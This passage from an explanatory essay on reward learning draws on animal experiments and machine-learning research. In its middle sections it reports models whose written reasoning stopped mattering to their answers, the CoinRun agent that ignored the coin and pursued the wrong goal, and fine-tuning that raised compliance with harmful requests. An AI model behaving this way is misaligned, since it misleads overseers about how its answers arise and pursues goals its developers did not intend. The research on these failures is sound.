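| One hypothesis at a time, forgetting which have failed | 77 |
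| One hypothesis at a time, without repeats | 39 |
| All 40 hypotheses at once | About 7 |

Even the most forgetful learner does far better than one that treats a million arrangements separately. In *Learning what is relevant for rewards via value-based serial hypothesis testing*, Song, Niv and Cai found evidence that people both adjust the values of features gradually and test one hypothesis at a time, with a balance that depends on how complex they have been told the task is.

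Unreliable rewards make learning slower. In the games where choosing the target earned a point 75% of the time and any other choice earned one 25% of the time, each result carries at most 0.19 bits of information about which feature is the target. Picking out one feature in nine takes 3.2 bits, so even the best possible learner would need at least 17 turns on average to be sure. Leong and colleagues' participants had 25 turns per game and counted as having learned if they chose the target on each of the last five. On average, they did so in only 11.3 of 25 games. If the lock were equally unreliable, the best possible learner would need at least 28 tries instead of seven.

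The problem is more serious when features matter only in combination. Suppose the first code works when the lamp and the curtain match (on and open, or off and closed), and the second works when they don't. Neither the lamp nor the curtain predicts anything on its own, because the first code works half the time whether the lamp is on or off, and whether the curtain is open or closed. A learner that attends to whichever single feature has brought the most reward will never find a reason to attend to either. It has to consider the 190 pairs of features, or perhaps the 1,140 groups of three.

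A learner can also narrow its attention too early. The lamp might indicate the right code nine times in ten, while the position of a chair indicates it every time. A learner that attends only to the lamp would succeed so often that it may never notice the chair.

Reward can therefore teach a learner what to attend to fairly easily when the learner already has a short list of features and one of them is informative by itself. Participants in these experiments had a very short list, and the experimenters made sure that one dimension was enough. Leong and colleagues describe the benefit as narrowing 27 possible objects to the three faces, landmarks or tools that matter. A learner in an ordinary room first has to produce the list of features, which is a form of candidate generation.

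### Credit over time

Credit also has to reach earlier steps. In temporal-difference learning, value spreads back from the reward by only one situation per trip, so the thirsty animal needed three trips before the gate gained any value. An eligibility trace speeds this up. Each situation gets a trace of 1 when the animal visits it, and the trace then fades by a fixed fraction at each step. When a prediction error occurs, the value of every situation changes by

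learning rate × prediction error × trace

Suppose the trace halves at each step. When the animal first drinks at the well, the trace is 1 for the well, 0.5 for the tree and 0.25 for the gate. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an error of 1, all three gain value at once:

| Values after the first trip | Gate | Tree | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| With traces | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

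The gate reaches 0.13 on the first trip, as it did on the third without traces.

However, the trace measures only how recent a step was. If the animal stopped to scratch itself at the tree, scratching gets as much credit as walking on towards the well. The animal needs more trips, some without scratching, to separate the two. Traces also fade quickly over long tasks. One that keeps 90% of its strength at each step falls to about 0.00003 of its original strength after 100 steps. A trace that fades more slowly would credit earlier steps, but also many more irrelevant ones.

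Experiments suggest that the trace in people fades more with each decision they make than with time. In rats, the length of the gap matters less for some connections than for others. Rats can learn to avoid a taste after a single illness that began hours later, a much longer gap than the 500 seconds Thorndike thought too long for a cat in a puzzle box. Their bias towards blaming food for illness seems to help them identify when the cause occurred as well as which feature mattered, because they can ignore most of what happened in between.

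### Which tokens carry the learning

GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same score, so the model can separate useful tokens from useless ones only by averaging over many answers.

Suppose a solution contains 300 choices between two equally likely options, and only one of them decides whether the answer is right. The baseline is 0.5 and the learning rate is very small. In units of the learning rate, each answer pushes the decisive choice by 0.25 in the right direction and each of the other 299 by 0.25 in a random direction. After 100 answers, the pushes on the decisive choice add up to 25, while those on an irrelevant choice mostly cancel, typically leaving about 2.5.

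Averaging works well here because a single choice determines whether the answer is right. If the better option only raises the chance of a right answer from 45% to 55%, the model needs 10,000 answers to reach the same ratio of ten to one. Minsky was therefore right to worry about a million decisions. Giving equal credit to many separate choices can work, but learning becomes very slow when each choice makes only a small difference.

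*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, examines which tokens matter most in training. Most tokens in a written solution are nearly certain given what comes before them, such as the end of a long word. A minority come at points where the model could continue in several ways, for example by writing "suppose" or "however". Qwen3 models trained only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens performed about as well as those trained on all tokens, and the larger models performed better. Training only on the other four fifths worked much worse.

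Williams's rule explains part of this. In the simple case where each option has its own score, the update to the chosen token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For the same reward, a token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets an update 500 times as large as one with a probability of 0.999. But uncertainty is only a rough guide to importance, because a model may be equally unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore" when the choice makes no difference to the proof.

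A process reward can direct credit more precisely, but it depends on someone or something being able to judge the steps.

### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

Equal credit also rewards a model's written reasoning whenever its answer is correct, whether or not the model used that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how often the answer depends on the written reasoning.

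They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. They then compared the probability it gave to its original answer with the probability it gave after the full reasoning, and called the average difference the causal importance of reasoning. If the probability is 0.89 with almost no reasoning and 0.90 with all of it, the model had effectively decided beforehand. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90 as the model reasons, the reasoning mattered.

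A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers removed the final answer from the text and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. Its accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, near the minimum of 0. In one grid task, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In a geometry task, it wrote out the equations of lines and used them to find where the lines met.

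The researchers also trained versions of the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these versions did as well as those trained with reasoning or slightly better, by about five percentage points on average. On the remaining tasks, the versions trained with reasoning did better by 18 points. The written reasoning was therefore mostly useless where both measures were low. Reward had reinforced it there only because it came before a correct answer, much as a cat might repeat an irrelevant movement it made just before the door opened.

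We can't conclude from this that reasoning models in general ignore their reasoning, because the models tested had at most 7 billion parameters and many of the tasks didn't need written reasoning. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved. Reward probably favours useful reasoning when a model can't get the answer any other way, as in the harder competition problems that DeepSeek used. But a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of this, because across the 40 tasks it didn't correlate significantly with the change in causal importance.

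Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, they began each training run with 64 worked explanations by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, and then trained the model by reward as usual. Causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy was higher too. The explanations gave the model better candidates for reward to reinforce.

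The other remedy was to add either measure to the reward for a correct answer. This made the reasoning more important and easier to check, and accuracy stayed about the same. The model needed no examples from a stronger model, but its designers had to decide that the reasoning should matter and find a way to measure it. The extra reward did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks that the model had almost never solved before training.

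## How learning carries over to new cases

Suppose the lock with four dials has the serial number 4891 on its back and opens with the code 1984. Two learners open it. One remembers the code, and the other remembers the rule "reverse the serial number". Both get a reward of 1 and can now open this lock again. The next lock has the serial number 7305 and the code 5037. The learner who remembers the rule opens it on the first try, while the learner who remembers 1984 has to start again.

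They could not have learned from the reward which lesson was right. A bigger reward would have strengthened both lessons, and so would opening the same lock a hundred times. Another rule, subtracting 2,907 from the serial number, also gives 1984, but it gives 4398 for the next lock. The learner can tell the rules apart only on a lock for which they give different codes, and has to decide what to try on that lock before any reward comes.

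A rule could pair each of the 10,000 serial numbers with any of the 10,000 codes. The locks opened so far therefore fit a vast number of rules equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. For any new serial number, the rules that fit those locks are split evenly among the 10,000 possible codes. A learner with no preference between rules would have to guess, however many locks it had opened. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some rules over others, and the bias has to suit the problem. A preference for short rules could mislead it here, because "always try 1984" is shorter than "reverse the serial number".

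### How animals generalise

Psychologists can measure an animal's bias by rewarding the animal in one situation and testing it in others. In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish gave pigeons food for pecking a key lit in one colour, then showed them other colours without food. The birds pecked most at the original colour and less at colours further from it. Psychologists call the resulting curve a generalisation gradient. The food had come only with the original colour, so the birds' own bias, not the rewards, determined how steeply the pecking fell off.

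In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed that these curves follow a general law, in which the response falls exponentially with psychological distance:

response to new case = response to old case × e^(−d/k)

Here d is the distance between the two cases and k measures how widely the learner generalises. If k is 2, the response falls to 37% at a distance of 2, to 14% at 4 and to 5% at 6.

Psychological distance differs from physical distance. Red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet most people find them more alike than red and green. Shepard worked out psychological distances from data on how often people and animals confuse one thing with another or respond to both alike. He could then use the distances to explain the same kind of data without circularity, because the data could easily have failed to fit a flat map. Ten colours, for example, form 45 pairs, and a flat map has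 to account for all 45 distances with only 20 coordinates.

Shepard also explained why the curve should be exponential. Suppose a bird eats a caterpillar and finds it good, but doesn't know what range of lengths is good to eat. If the range is 10 millimetres wide and could lie anywhere that includes the first caterpillar's length, a caterpillar 2 millimetres longer has an 80% chance (1 − 2/10) of falling inside it. If the range is 4 millimetres wide, the chance is 50%. Averaging over many possible widths gives a curve close to an exponential, and the exact assumptions about width make little difference. The bird must still assume that good caterpillars come in a continuous range, which is itself a bias.

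Experience can change how sharply responses fall off as a stimulus differs from the one used in training. In 1960, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison trained some pigeons to peck for food while a tone of constant pitch played continuously. In later tests, these birds pecked about equally at every pitch. Other birds got food for pecking only when the tone was on, and they later pecked much more at the original pitch than at others. They had heard no other pitch during training, so learning that the tone signaled food was apparently enough to make them respond selectively to its pitch.

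### How neural networks generalise

In a neural network, one can calculate how far a lesson will carry. Suppose a network estimates the value of whatever it sees, and a reward shows that its estimate for input x was wrong. Training changes each parameter by the learning rate, times the error, times the gradient of the estimate for x, which measures how strongly that parameter affects the estimate. The same parameters also affect the estimate for another input, y. For a small update,

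change for y ≈ learning rate × error × overlap of the gradients for x and y

To find the overlap, one multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results.

Suppose the value of an object is the sum of the weights of its features. The gradient is then the list of features. All weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The learner eats a red berry and receives a reward of 1.

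| Object | Red | Round | Small | Overlap with red berry | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red berry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Black berry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Grey pebble | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The black berry gains value even though the learner has never tasted one, but the pebble gains value too. A learner with an extra feature for the smell of fruit would raise the berry's value more than the pebble's. If a learner had a separate weight for every object, there would be no overlap between objects, so it would learn only about red berries.

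The reward determines the error, but the learner's representation (the features it uses to describe its inputs) determines which other cases the resulting update affects. In a deep network, training also changes the representation, so the features of two inputs may overlap more or less as learning continues. A language model begins reward training with a representation it learned by predicting text.

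### Chomsky and Skinner

The need to say what counts as similar was central to a dispute about language. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech in the terms he used for rats and pigeons: stimulus, response and reinforcement. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that these terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. An experimenter with a pigeon decides beforehand that the stimulus is a light and the response is a peck. But when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the remark to some subtle property of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the viewer might have said instead that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low. Skinner could name a suitable property for each remark, but he had to hear the remark first to know which property to name.

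Chomsky made the same complaint about similarity. People constantly say and understand sentences they have never encountered. A behaviourist can say that they generalise from similar sentences, but this explains nothing unless someone specifies beforehand which sentences count as similar. The problem resembles the circularity that Meehl discussed in the law of effect.

In 1970, the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied that Skinner had hypothesised that the principles found in the laboratory also govern speech. He added that many causes act on a remark at once, including the listener and the speaker's recent history, so a behaviourist should expect different remarks about the same painting. Behaviourists can test what controls a remark by changing one thing at a time, such as by straightening the painting to see whether people stop calling it crooked.

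This reply shows that Skinner's terms can have a definite meaning, but nobody had run such tests on more than a small part of ordinary speech. Chomsky's objection therefore seems right about Skinner's book, though not about every theory that uses reward. Shepard's distances and the overlap between gradients both specify similarity before the learner meets the new case, by describing how the learner represents the world. Chomsky complained mostly that Skinner had left out what the speaker contributes.

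### Harlow's monkeys

Even if carry-over depends on the learner's bias, reward might explain it by teaching a good bias. The classic evidence that reward can do this comes from a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, which Torsell and Barrett describe and try to explain in *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*. Eight rhesus monkeys had to choose between two objects, such as a handkerchief and a small pillow. Food was always under the same object, while the objects changed places at random. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones, and he repeated this process for 344 problems.

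At first the monkeys learned each problem gradually, as Thorndike's cats did. By the end, they chose the right object on the second trial about 97% of the time. They stayed with the first object if it had food under it and switched if it didn't. Some monkeys solved 20 to 30 problems in a row without a mistake after the first blind choice. No object carried over from one problem to the next, so the monkeys must have learned a better way of learning. Harlow called this a learning set and wrote that it frees the animal from "Thorndikian bondage", meaning slow learning by trial and error.

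Torsell and Barrett show how a learner could achieve this with little more than reward and punishment. Their simulated monkey draws balls from urns. One urn determines whether it attends to the objects or their positions, and others determine which object or side it chooses. After a success, it adds balls of the kinds it drew, and after a failure it removes some. When a new problem begins, the urns for objects and positions go back to one ball of each kind, but the urn for attention keeps its contents. The monkey can therefore learn over many problems to attend to objects rather than positions.

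The amounts it adds and removes for objects and positions also grow. In the first problem, a success adds one ball, so a monkey that attends to the objects and has found food under the pillow chooses the pillow again two thirds of the time. Both amounts then increase by 0.0004 each trial, or about 1.5 over the experiment's 3,808 trials. By the end, one success raises the chance of repeating the choice to about 78%, and one failure makes a switch almost certain. In every block of problems, the simulated success rates are on average within six percentage points of Harlow's.

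Punishment is essential to this result. A learner that only strengthens successes can get the second trial right at most 75% of the time. Its first guess is right half the time, and it can then repeat that choice, but when the first guess is wrong it learns nothing and must guess again.

In this model, the amounts grow whatever happens to the monkey. Torsell and Barrett therefore built a second model in which the amounts depend on experience. If the learner repeats a successful choice and succeeds again, it strengthens successes by 2% more in future, and if the repeat fails, by 2% less. It adjusts its punishments similarly, increasing them when it repeats a failed choice and fails again. In 1,000 simulated runs, the learner got 92.9% of choices right on average over the last 100 problems, where the best possible score was 95%. But in 45 of those runs it had learned to attend to position,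 and it did no better than chance.

The second model is probably the best support so far for the mechanism claim, because the rule that improves learning is itself a kind of reinforcement. Its designers still helped it by giving the learner only two features to choose between and by clearing its urns at the start of every problem, so it never had to work out that a new problem had begun. The model's fit also does not show how real monkeys learn. Torsell and Barrett found that two quite different ways of learning, raising the amounts by a fixed percentage and raising them by a fixed number, fitted Harlow's data about equally well.

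### Agents that learn to learn

Artificial agents can develop learning habits in much the same way. In meta-reinforcement learning, which several groups introduced around 2016, an agent practises on a large family of related tasks. It has a short-term memory, and its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed. Over many tasks, training with reward slowly adjusts its parameters until it uses this information well. It can then learn a new task by changing only its memory, while its parameters stay fixed. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave such an agent a version of Harlow's problem with pictures, and it learned to choose correctly after a single trial.

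An agent could learn to open locks in a town where each building uses one rule for all its locks. In some buildings the code is the lock's serial number reversed, and in others it is the serial number minus 2,907. After training in thousands of buildings, the agent can enter a new one, try both rules on the first lock, and use the one that works to open the rest. It can learn the building's rule from one success because earlier rewards have already narrowed the possibilities to two.

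The blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* distinguishes between the ability to improve from experience and the algorithm that produces it. A network can also acquire this ability through supervised learning, for example by training to predict better performances from records of weaker ones. An agent can therefore learn quickly from rewards without having acquired that ability through reward.

### Reward or worked examples

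Researchers have also asked whether language models generalise better from rewards or from examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a trained model learns to imitate worked examples token by token. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to answer with directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The question always stated the current rule.

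| Test with new rule | Before | After training by reward | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, with pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation. Reward also helped when only the appearance of the task changed. Training with reward on routes in New York raised the model's score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

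The comparison isolates the effect of reward less cleanly than the title suggests. The starting model already had some fine-tuning, and without it, training by reward failed completely because the model's rambling answers contained nothing to reward. The model trained by reward also learned from more than a single number, since it saw a checker's comments on its earlier attempts and could revise them. With ten rounds of checking, its score under the new rule rose by about 6 points, but with one round it rose by only half a point.

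Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler reason for the failure of fine-tuning. They used the puzzle Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Their fine-tuning examples always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". A Qwen model trained on these examples had a success rate of 0.98 on ordinary puzzles, but 0 when the instructions renamed the moves. When the researchers kept the new names in the instructions but accepted only answers that used the old ones, it scored 0.93, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use the new names.

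When the wording was fixed, "write *up*" and "write whatever word the instructions give for *up*" worked equally well in every example, much like the two lessons of the first lock. When Lin and colleagues used random words for the moves in each example, only the second lesson worked, and the model scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on renamed moves. A model trained by reward scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

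Varying the words did not help with harder puzzles, such as those with a second box. For these, the model also needed examples with written reasoning. With both changes, it did better than the reward-trained model on every Sokoban test. However, the reasoning came from another model that had learned these tasks by reward, and the researchers chose the best version of each model partly by its scores on the same tests.

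Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also note that a model learning by reward typically makes eight attempts at each question, while fine-tuning often uses one correct solution. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other problems. Training by reward raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning with one solution per question did less well. Fine-tuning did as well as reward when they matched the total number of attempts, about 138,000. It did better than reward when nine tenths of the solutions came from the reward-trained model and one tenth from a stronger model. The larger sets of solutions contained more of the rarer methods, which may be what carried over to other subjects.

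How well learning carries over also depends on the length of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that fine-tuning on long mathematical solutions often made a model worse at other tasks at first, then better than before. Someone who stopped early would wrongly conclude that the training doesn't generalise. They also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on solutions to a simple arithmetic game, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model had probably picked up habits such as checking and backtracking. Weaker models mostly just wrote longer answers. Fine-tuning on long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

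These results contradict the view that reward generalises and imitation only memorises. But reward has a practical advantage, because a model that learns from its own attempts produces varied examples that nobody has to write. Lin's and Hou's groups both got many of their best examples from reward-trained models.

### The right skill and the wrong target

When two goals earn the same reward in training, an agent may learn to pursue the wrong one competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but it usually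 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of skill. The reward was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin to illustrate one way an AI system can come to pursue goals its developers did not intend, and treats a badly chosen reward as a separate problem.

Langosco and colleagues showed the agent's bias more directly in a second experiment. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards had fitted "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" equally well, so the preference for colour over shape came from something else about the network or its training.

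When two goals earn the same reward in training, a little variety can help an agent learn the intended one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins at varied positions in only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

A different learner may also draw a different lesson from the same rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. The first agent received no rewards in the new levels but kept learning from seeing them, so it had more information than the standard agent.

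Training may still produce the wrong goal when 2% of levels distinguish it from the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is worth at most 1 and lies elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore never correct this behaviour. In this maze and one other task, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third task, 1% was enough.

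Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program gives it more of those mazes. With all the regret-based methods they tried, the mouse learned to go to the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels had cheese outside the corner. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible reward and its estimates were poor. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, and some way to find or create them.

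### How far variety can replace bias

*Just Ask for Generalization* argues that large amounts of varied data matter more than clever biases built into a model. The lock example shows how far this can hold. Suppose a learner considers only rules it can write in 20 bits, of which there are about a million. If a wrong rule gives the right code by luck one time in 10,000, about 100 wrong rules survive the first lock, and on average only 0.01 survive the second. A learner with a much weaker bias, which allows rules of up to 40 bits, starts with about a trillion rules but needs only four locks. A learner that allows every possible rule, however, still has to guess after 9,000 locks.

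A few varied cases can therefore make up for a large loss of bias, but not a total one. The cases also have to vary in the right way. Training the Sokoban model with new names for the moves taught it to read its instructions, but not to handle a second box. And an agent trained by small updates doesn't drop a rule the first time it fails, although the lock calculation assumes it does. This is why the mouse could keep running to the corner even when that rule failed in one maze in a hundred.

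A bias learned from experience can also hurt performance when a new problem follows a different rule. Harlow's monkeys learned to stay after a success and switch after a failure because this worked in hundreds of problems. Torsell and Barrett suggest testing what monkeys do when the food moves to the other object after every trial. A monkey that kept strictly to the old habit would find the food at most once, whereas one that chose at random would find it half the time.

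## What is learned without reward

Harlow's monkeys got better at learning because the same habits had brought them rewards on hundreds of problems. But animals also seem to learn things that bring no reward at the time. For example, someone who has walked around a town for a week can go straight to the bakery the first time they want bread, although nobody rewarded them for learning the streets.

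Learning without reward is the main evidence against the signal claim, the view that reward is the only teaching signal a learner needs. Experiments can show that animals use other signals. Whether a learner needs them is a separate question, which researchers can test more directly by removing those signals from artificial agents.

### Latent learning

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions. At each junction, one way led on and the other led to a dead end. Each rat ran the maze once a day, and the experimenters counted how many dead ends it entered. Blaisdell describes three groups:

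| Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
|---|---|
| Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never | Stayed fairly high |
| None for ten days, then every day from the eleventh | Stayed fairly high, then dropped sharply on the twelfth day |

After one meal, the third group did about as well as the rats that had found food every day.

The rats had apparently learned the layout during the ten days without food, and only used it once food gave them a reason to. Tolman called this latent learning. A simple reward-driven rule can't easily explain it. In basic temporal-difference learning, value spreads back one junction per rewarded trip, so the rats would have needed about 14 meals before the first junction gained any value. An eligibility trace that halves at each junction would reach the first one in a single trip, but with a strength of only about 0.0001. A trace that faded more slowly would also credit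 the dead ends the rat entered on the way.

Blaisdell objects that the new food might itself have quickly trained new habits. He therefore gives more weight to experiments in which rats stopped pressing a lever after the food it delivered had made them ill elsewhere, since no new reward followed the press. He applies the same objection to a 1949 study by Tolman and Gleitman, in which rats found equal amounts of food in a dark box and a lit box at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze. After receiving shocks in a separate dark room, the rats avoided the dark box. The objection seems weaker here, because no turn in the maze had ever led to a shock.

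The rats may also have been rewarded without food. Leaving the maze might be a relief, and running into a dead end might be a mild punishment. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed as an error the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. He is right that they don't prove it, but if small rewards had been strengthening the correct turns all along, the rats should have been making those turns before the food arrived. Anyone who explains the learning by these rewards would have to say why ten days of them had so little effect on behaviour until the eleventh.

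### A record of what follows what

The rats' knowledge could have been quite simple. Suppose the thirsty animal from earlier sections often walks from the gate to the tree and then to the well, but the well is dry. It can still learn how strongly each place leads to each of the others. Computer scientists call such a record a successor representation, and the value of a place follows from it:

V(place) = Σ M(place, other place) × reward at other place

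M is the expected number of visits to one place when starting from another, counting the current visit and discounting later ones by γ. With γ at 0.9, the animal learns that M is 0.81 from the gate to the well, 0.9 from the tree to the well, and 1 from the well to itself. When it first finds water at the well, with a reward of 1, the values of the gate, tree and well immediately become 0.81, 0.9 and 1, without the repeated trips that ordinary temporal-difference learning needs.

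The learner can acquire M with the temporal-difference rule by using a separate prediction error for each place instead of a single error for reward. These errors occur whether or not there is any water.

Such a record holds less information than a map. If a gap opens in a hedge between the gate and the well, M doesn't change until the animal walks through the gap, whereas a traveller with a map could work out the shortcut. Tolman believed that rats had such maps, and his best-known evidence came from a "sunburst" maze. Rats first learned an indirect route to food. When that route was blocked and a fan of new paths opened, they tended to choose the path that led straight to the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting. The evidence that rats learn about a maze without food is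 therefore much stronger than the evidence that they learn a map of it.

### Sensory preconditioning

Sensory preconditioning is a cleaner test, because the experimenter controls exactly what the animal could have learned and when. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* describes the usual design, with four cues such as different sounds:

| Stage | Test cues | Control cues |
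|---|---|---|
| Pairing | A, then B, with no food | C, then D, with no food |
| Conditioning | B, then sugar pellets | D alone |
| Test | A alone | C alone |

In the test, rats look for food more when they hear A than when they hear C. Neither sound has ever come with food, so the difference must come from the link between A and B, which the rats learned without reward.

The basic temporal-difference rule predicts no difference. In the first stage there is no reward and B has no value, so the prediction error at A is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. In the second stage B gains value, but the rat never hears A, so A's value should still be zero when the test begins.

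However, hearing B during conditioning may remind a rat of A, and A might then gain some value from the pellets. *Preconditioned cues have no value* tested this by checking whether rats would work to hear A. Animals will often press a lever just to hear a sound that has gained value of its own, and the rats did so for B but not for A. They evidently expected food after A because they could connect A to B and B to food, without A itself having gained value.

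Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, tested whether dopamine takes part in this learning. They used blocking, but with a neutral cue, X, as the predicted event instead of a reward. Once A reliably predicted X, rats that heard A and C together before X learned little about C. When the experimenters activated dopamine neurons as X began, the rats did learn that C led to X. After X had come to predict food, these rats looked for food when they heard C. In a separate experiment, suppressing the same neurons between two cues prevented rats from learning the link they would normally learn between those cues.

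Dopamine might still have worked by attaching a little value to the cues. A follow-up, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, tested this using the fact that rats respond more to A after a moderate number of pairings with B, usually 12, but less again after 48. If dopamine adds value, activating it many times should make rats respond more. If it speeds up learning about the pairing, rats should need fewer pairings to reach the stage where they respond less. The rats did reach that stage sooner.

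These experiments are hard to explain if dopamine signals only reward prediction errors. Some researchers have proposed that dopamine neurons compute errors in predicting many features of what comes next, including reward. If so, the brain may use much the same rule to learn with and without reward, as the successor representation does, but reward would not be the rule's only input.

### Mice in virtual corridors

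Experiments with sounds and mazes test knowledge of what follows what. Reward might still be necessary for learning to see, since many studies have found that neurons in the visual cortex change as animals learn a visual task. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista et al., 2025) tested whether these changes depend on the task.

Their mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed patches from large photographs, for example of leaves in one corridor and circles in another. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of the two corridors. A second group ran through the same corridors for a similar period but wasn't thirsty and never got water there. A third saw only striped walls. Before and after this experience, the researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once, and measured how well each neuron distinguished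 the corridors:

d′ = (average response in corridor 1 − average response in corridor 2) / average of the two standard deviations

A neuron whose responses average 3 in one corridor and 2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, has a d′ of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

In a group of visual areas towards the middle of the brain, many more neurons became selective in both the rewarded and the unrewarded mice. This didn't happen in the mice that had seen stripes, so running through virtual corridors alone did not cause it. When the researchers introduced a second patch of the leaf photograph, neurons in both groups came to separate it from the first, even though only the rewarded mice had a reason to tell the patches apart. For them, the first patch came with water and the second did not.

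One change appeared only in the rewarded mice. In visual areas nearer the front of the brain, some neurons became active in the corridor with water and went quiet when the water came. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward. Together, the results are roughly what one would expect if mice learn what the world looks like by looking at it, and then learn from reward which parts matter. The main comparison included only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice, so it could have missed moderate differences between the groups.

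The researchers then asked whether looking without reward helps a mouse learn a task later. Eleven mice spent ten days running through the picture corridors without water, seven ran through striped ones, and five did neither. All of them then trained for five days with water in one picture corridor. On the first day the water was delivered automatically, and from the second day the mice had to lick to get it.

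On the second day, the mice that already knew the pictures distinguished the corridors better than either of the other groups, but by the fourth day the three groups were about equal. This fits the idea that the earlier changes in the cortex were useful, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. On the first day, the mice that had seen stripes were also ahead of those with no experience, so part of the benefit probably came from being used to virtual corridors. The difference between the picture and stripe groups was statistically significant only on the second day (p = 0.035), and the researchers didn't correct for comparing them on each of five days. The experiment's evidence that the visual cortex changes without reward is stronger than its evidence for how useful those changes are.

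Computer models provide similar evidence. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compared artificial networks with recordings from mice. Networks that learned from images without labels matched the mouse cortex much better than networks trained to name objects, and they also transferred better to new kinds of scene. In primates, both kinds of network had matched the cortex about equally well. Labels aren't rewards, so this comparison concerns whether the cortex needs a teacher of any kind, and only indirectly whether it needs reward.

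### Why the senses might learn from prediction

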